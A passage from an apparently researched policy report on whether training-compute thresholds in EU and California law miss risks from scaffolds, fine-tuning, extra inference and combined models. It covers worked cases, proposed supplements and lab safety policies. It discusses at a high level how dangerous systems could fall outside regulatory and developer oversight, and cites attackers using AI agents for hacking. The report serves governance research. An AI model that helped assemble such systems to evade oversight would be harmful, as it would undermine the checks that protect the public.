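Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission presents the code as a practical tool for compliance. Following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider has complied. Only official technical standards could create that presumption, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

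California's law also covers some harm from combined systems. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model contributing to the death or serious injury of dozens of people, or to at least $1 billion in damage. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the dangers the law names include cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention and expert-level help with biological weapons. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law exempts harm that a model causes together with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute". A developer therefore can't exclude a risk just because someone else supplied the other software.

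The condition about human intervention may matter more for hacking. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A similar attack could do great damage and still fall outside the definition's section on cyberattacks.

Reporting can also reveal problems that a developer didn't expect. California must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so developers don't have to file a report every time someone obtains the weights.

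### Five worked cases

The following cases apply the EU and California rules to typical forms of recombination. The covered language model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and its developer has more than $500 million in revenue and offers the model in both places. The open-weight models each took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and their capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The Commission has not designated any of them as a model with systemic risk. "Frontier duties" means the duties that apply to models with systemic risk in the EU and to models above 10²⁶ operations in California.

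| Case | Who has duties | Who has no frontier duties |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up builds an agent on the covered model, which it reaches over the internet | The model's developer, in both places | The start-up, though EU rules for AI systems may apply to it |
| Someone adds strong tools to an open-weight model | The model's provider has basic EU duties, such as a copyright policy | The provider and the person adding the tools |
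| Someone makes five such models work together | Each model's provider has the same basic EU duties | All the providers and the person joining the models |
| Another company fine-tunes the covered model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The original developer, in both places, and possibly the fine-tuner in California | The fine-tuner, in the EU |
| The covered model operates a protein model trained with 3 × 10²² FLOP | The language model's developer, in both places | The protein model's developer and the person joining the models |

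In the first case, the start-up knows most about the scaffold, but the model's developer has to assess the risk. If the agent talks to people in the EU, the start-up must tell them they are dealing with AI. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes this rule, which aims to reduce deception and doesn't require the start-up to test for dangerous capabilities.

Training the five models in the third case took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, four times the European threshold. That compute would count as one total if the models' weights were merged, but not when the models only exchange messages, even if together they can do something that none of them can do alone.

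In the fourth case, the fine-tuning uses 1% of the original compute, far below one third. If the fine-tuner works through the developer's online service and never controls the weights, the Commission might regard the original developer as having made the change. The developer would then have to cover the new version in its risk assessment.

The protein model in the fifth case is too small for any of these thresholds. A larger one could still fall outside the European threshold, which applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission says that some specialised models, such as one that predicts the weather, aren't general-purpose even if they were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The revoked American order would have covered a model trained with that much compute on biological sequences.

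In the second and third cases, the Commission could create frontier duties by designating one of the models, but those duties would fall on that model's provider, not on the person who added the tools or joined the models. Criminal law applies to anyone who uses such a system in an attack, whatever the size of the models.

### MIRI's proposal for much lower limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team wants countries to agree to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until they know how to build it safely. Ruiloba Portilla sets out the proposed agreement's three limits:

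- Developers would have to declare training runs above 10²² FLOP, get approval for them and accept oversight.
- The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It would also prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

The AI Act and SB 53 let developers train models of any size if they meet certain duties, whereas this agreement would ban the largest training runs. Its main limit on training compute is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold and a hundredth of SB 53's. GPT-4 used about 20 times that limit, and even a model like GPT-3 would need approval.

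The separate limit on post-training would cover some recombination that current laws do not. Fine-tuning GPT-4 with 1% of its original compute would use about twice the compute the limit allows, but whoever did it would not count as a new provider under the EU's one-third rule. In the worked cases, the limits would prevent anyone from training another open-weight model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The protein model would need approval if the limits also applied to specialised models.

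Smaller changes would still fall below these limits. Eight H100 chips running for a week at half their peak speed perform about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a quarter of the amount a developer would have to declare. None of the three limits counts tools, scaffolds or the computation used to run a finished model. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training limits remain workable, but recommends that they account for the capability inference can add.

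## Whether thresholds fail, and what could supplement them

Laws that count only training compute leave out the tools, scaffolds and inference compute that can make an existing model more dangerous. The argument that such laws will fail has four premises:

1. Danger no longer follows training compute closely.
2. Gains after training are large in dangerous domains.
3. People outside the rules can obtain these gains.
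4. Tests before release can't foresee them.

If all four premises are true, someone could assemble a dangerous system without giving any regulator a reason to look at it. But the evidence supports some better than others, and a new rule that addresses one may do nothing about the rest.

### Whether danger still follows training compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models had begun to beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it set its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

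These examples compare parameter counts, which are not the same as training compute. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as much data.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), by Somala, Ho and Krier, compares two uses of compute more directly. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond when it reasoned at length, while GPT-4o, the model they think OpenAI built it from, scored 48%. They estimate that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. A threshold that adds up operations counts both uses equally.

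Somala and colleagues also point to compute that the usual total leaves out. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but needed 3% of the compute. Developers also use compute on reward models, which score another model's answers during training. A finished model's abilities also depend on its tools and inference budget.

Only the last of these problems concerns recombination. Lawmakers could reduce the others by counting more kinds of training, as the European guidelines already do for private synthetic data. But Somala and colleagues doubt that simple updates will be enough, because researchers don't understand well how different kinds of training affect capability or one another.

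Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More training compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but none of these relationships is perfect. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which developers must report to regulators and test their models. The test results would then determine most of the protective measures.

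The European Union already regulates online platforms in a similar way. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. Users are easy to count, and their number identifies the platforms that deserve a closer look, although it doesn't measure how harmful a platform is.

Heim and Koessler think Hooker pays too little attention to this limited role. All three oppose using compute as the only measure of risk, so they disagree mainly about whether a fixed number makes a good filter. False alarms do limited harm because further tests can clear a harmless model. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may ever test a model below the threshold.

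Compute thresholds become more likely to miss dangerous capabilities as training becomes more efficient. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in two and a half years. At the 60-fold yearly pace estimated by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that tenfold drop would take about seven months. A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 could make up the same difference as soon as someone attached it to a model.

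The first premise therefore holds for any threshold that stays fixed for several years. Training compute still helps identify the next leading models before anyone can test them, and Somala and colleagues expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute.

### Whether later gains are large enough to matter

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord argues that extra inference threatens to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

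effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and a user gives it 10,000 times the normal inference compute. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It would match a model well above California's threshold, even though its training compute was only a tenth of the European one. Ord expects people to use this much inference first for a small number of important tasks, because it would cost too much for general use.

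The main limit, as Ord acknowledges, is that many methods stop improving beyond some amount of compute. He also notes that developers were quickly raising that amount. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

Ruiloba Portilla concluded that such plateaus in the test data somewhat weaken Ord's example. The two roughly agree on how much training compute can be replaced with extra inference, but they disagree about how much extra inference a model can use before it stops improving. Newer models can generally use more inference before they plateau.

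Heim and Koessler also expect limits. They think enhancements will improve gradually and are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training. Some enhancements also work better on larger models, which would keep the larger models ahead. Like Hooker, they rely on the survey by Davidson and colleagues and summarise its results as gains of roughly 5 to 20 times, but they draw the opposite conclusion.

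The leapfrogging argument is about which model is ahead, but harm depends on whether a model is capable enough to cause it. Suppose an attack requires the ability of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and used without a scaffold. A new scaffold then improves every model as much as ten times more training compute would. The 10²⁶ model is still ahead of a 10²⁵ model in the same scaffold, but the 10²⁵ model can now carry out the attack too.

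There is good evidence that later gains are large for hacking. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a twentyfold larger inference budget added about as much capability as a year of new models did at the earlier pace of progress. The evidence in biology is much weaker. The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from language models alone, and it didn't test adding specialised tools. Hooker points out that a user could put sensitive biological data directly into a model's prompt, which adds nothing to its training compute. This could plausibly produce a large gain, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

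### When the threshold catches the model underneath

A threshold that doesn't cover a system can still cover the model the system depends on. In the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers' scaffold would have added nothing to a count of training compute. But the scaffold depended on Claude, and Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do. Requiring the developer of such a model to test it, monitor its use and report incidents can therefore reduce the risk from a scaffold, even if the rule doesn't mention scaffolds.

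How much protection this gives depends on who controls the model:

- If a covered model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards and close accounts.
- If the developer publishes a covered model's weights, it must assess the risks first. Afterwards, it can't see what people do with their copies or take them back.
- If the model is below the threshold, its developer may have no duty to look for severe risks at all, unless a regulator designates the model.

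The best objection to the third premise is that people outside the rules still depend on developers inside them. Goemans and colleagues accept that most of the impressive demonstrations of scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, and most of the well-documented attacks involved commercial models. But the companies that sell those models wrote many of the reports of these attacks, and they can't see attacks that run entirely on private computers. Google found that the operators of exploit_agent, the fully automated attack system, ran part of it on local models. In hacking tests, the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by only four to seven months.

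The cost of inference offers some protection. Ord argues that open-weight models become less attractive, and less dangerous, if users must pay for a lot of inference to get good results. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* similarly suggests that a shift towards inference could somewhat reduce the value of securing a model's weights. But the cost would matter most to someone running a model for millions of users. An attacker may need only a few successes, and 100 million tokens with the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost about $46 in the UK institute's tests.

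A fixed compute threshold will also cover more of the underlying models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. This wider coverage would help with new systems built on those models, though regulators might struggle to check them all. It wouldn't help with smaller models or with weights that people had already downloaded.

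The third premise is therefore true of some dangerous systems but not all. An attacker has to deal with a developer that the law can reach if the attack requires the best closed model, but not if an older open-weight model is enough.

### What tests before release can foresee

Goemans and colleagues describe three ways that model-centred rules can fail. Developers may not discover what their model can do, they may not manage to make a known capability safe, and the harm from overlooking a capability may grow. Their paper focuses on the first, because a developer can't try every scaffold, budget and restricted dataset that others might later use.

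However, a developer only needs a reasonable upper limit on what people could achieve, which it can estimate in several ways without predicting the exact scaffold.

**Safety margins** trigger precautions before a model becomes dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set a compute threshold about ten times lower to allow for future enhancements. Under the 2028 forecasts, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would roughly double the number of models above it.

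The right margin also depends on how long people will keep using the model. Suppose enhancements improve efficiency 3-fold a year, as Anthropic informally estimated. A developer who can retest and restrict a model every six months needs about a 1.7-fold margin. People may still be using an open-weight model three years after its release, which would require a 27-fold margin. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, precautions for that model would have to start at 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the European threshold. The 3-fold estimate is very rough, and an old model may stop improving sooner, but a margin that suits a closed model could easily be too small for an open one.

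**Elicitation standards** specify how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's maximum ability. For example, an attacker with $1,000 could pay for about 100 hacking attempts at the UK institute's average cost of $10 per attempt. If a model succeeds in 3% of independent attempts, that attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who makes only ten attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no successes.

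**Repeat testing** deals with techniques that nobody knew about at release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, software repositories and social media for new ways to enhance models, then retest their deployed models. Heim and Koessler would repeat tests periodically and for each new family of enhanced models, because retesting every fine-tuned version would be impractical. If an open-weight model does badly, the developer can warn defenders but can't withdraw the model.

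**Forecasts** are meant to estimate the gap between what a model does now and what it could do with later enhancements. Goemans and colleagues think they are most promising for inference, where performance often follows a measurable curve. The effects of scaffolds are harder to forecast. Researchers struggle to measure even the present effects of restricted data and of interactions among many deployed agents. Goemans and colleagues don't think companies can yet base important safety decisions on forecasts.

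The fourth premise is too strong if it means that tests before release reveal nothing about later gains. A tester can allow for a larger budget or a somewhat better scaffold, but it is much harder to allow for data the tester has never seen, or for a missing component that suddenly makes a whole task possible once someone adds it.

### How the leading companies allow for later gains

Companies' safety policies mostly use thresholds on capability instead of compute. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates of top programmes. A proper test would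 consider the tools that such a team could add to the model.

Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Outsiders therefore can't work out the safety margin, which they could do from the pass marks in the company's 2023 policy. Anthropic now publishes risk reports on its models and safeguards, and aims to have independent experts review them.

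Anthropic has also changed its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has distinguished between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks careful developers could fall behind while less careful ones set the pace.

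Google DeepMind has a more explicit early warning. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" below its existing "critical" ones. When risks become significant at a tracked level, the company must assess and reduce them in proportion, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. Its overview page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, describes detecting dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life, which should include gains after release.

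OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice, but it says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A company that follows the European code's testing rules has to consider at least some recombination.

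These policies cover only the companies that adopt them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, lists twelve companies with such policies. DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of some of the most capable open models, isn't on the list.

### Supplements to compute thresholds

Several other measures could cover what compute thresholds miss. The table shows which premise each one mainly addresses, and whether it can affect someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

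| Supplement | Problem it mainly addresses | Reach over open-weight models on private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on capability | Danger doesn't follow training compute | Only before the developer releases the weights |
| Duties on builders of powerful systems | Gains after training are large | Only if authorities can identify the builder |
| Regulation of whole companies | Tests before release miss later gains | Only before release, or if a regulated company runs the model |
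| Agent identification | People outside the rules can obtain gains | Only where other services require identification |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | People outside the rules can obtain gains | None |
| Defences in society | Other controls fail or come too late | Yes, because they don't depend on controlling the model |

**Capability thresholds** measure something closer to danger than compute thresholds do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for using both because they have different functions. A compute threshold can select models for testing, and a capability threshold can then help decide which protections those models need.

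Good tests require money and expert staff, and their results depend on how well testers elicit a model's abilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable substitutes until governments can evaluate systems well. It also notes that a crude threshold does little harm if crossing it only means registering a model with the government. A crude threshold is harder to justify if crossing it restricts how companies may use the model.

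Hooker would replace the fixed number with an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that governments care about most. Regulators would examine the highest-scoring 5% to 10% of models each year. The cutoff would adjust automatically as models improve, and the workload would be predictable. But if developers released 200 models in a year, regulators would examine 10 to 20 whether none were dangerous or 50 were. An annual ranking of new models could also miss an old open-weight model that someone had improved with new tools.

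**Duties on builders of powerful systems** would apply to companies whose scaffolds make a model much more capable. Goemans and colleagues argue that such a company is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the added risk. It could run its own safety tests, particularly if its product specialises in coding, computer security or AI research. Product liability and data protection laws often already impose some duties. The model's developer could help by explaining what its tests covered.

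Regulators would struggle to find the few systems that matter among a huge number of ordinary products. They could require tests only when a system performs much better than its base model on dangerous tasks, but someone would first have to measure the difference. These duties also work best for a company that has customers and can be located. They would do little about an anonymous scaffold that people keep copying after its author withdraws it, as happened with ARTEX.

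**Regulation of whole companies** would cover how a developer manages risk across all its models and products. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a company policy that requires another review before a model gets much more time to reason. A company with such procedures could respond to a new kind of gain before lawmakers have named it. Governments could also require companies to register or obtain authorisation. Somala and colleagues also suggest regulating organisations, partly because it avoids arguments about which operations count as training.

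A company might follow the required procedures on paper without becoming safer. Licences could also protect large companies from new competitors. The approach works poorly when nobody is clearly responsible, such as when strangers combine an open-weight model with public tools.

**Agent identification** would give each AI agent a unique identity, so others could trace its actions to whoever runs it. Goemans and colleagues group identification with limits on what agents may access and rules for how they communicate. Tracing would be particularly useful when several agents cause harm together and no single model appears responsible.

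An attacker has no reason to label an agent honestly, so identification would restrict attackers only if websites, banks and other services refused unidentified agents and could tell an agent from a person. Even then, it would not affect work done entirely on a private computer, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws.

**Customer checks by cloud providers** would make it harder for attackers to rent computing power anonymously. Providers could verify their customers' identities, look for signs of dangerous work, or watch for unusual amounts of inference. Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work best together. For example, a suspicious request along with a sudden rise in computation could justify a closer look, unless the activity fitted a verified customer's known business.

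Privacy is the main obstacle. Critics argue that identity checks conflict with existing privacy rules, and inspecting the work of customers who rent hardware for their own models is even harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says providers could classify work using technical signs such as network traffic, but those signs change as models and training methods change. Dangerous inference may also be too small to notice, since a $10 hacking attempt wouldn't stand out at a large cloud company.

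None of this reaches people who own their chips, though controls built into the chips could in principle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that policies relying on hardware or compute controls often assume without demonstrating that these controls are technically feasible.

**Defences in society** make an attack harder to complete, whichever model the attacker uses. In biology, companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA and refuse dangerous ones. Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers with strong screening. That requirement doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and screening is still uneven across the industry. Where screening works, it can stop someone with an unregulated model and restricted data from getting the materials they need.

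However, each kind of attack needs its own defence, and someone has to pay for it even if no attack comes. DNA screening doesn't prevent hacking, for which the nearest equivalent is finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them. The same scaffolds can help find and repair these flaws, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed, but a repair protects only the people who install it.
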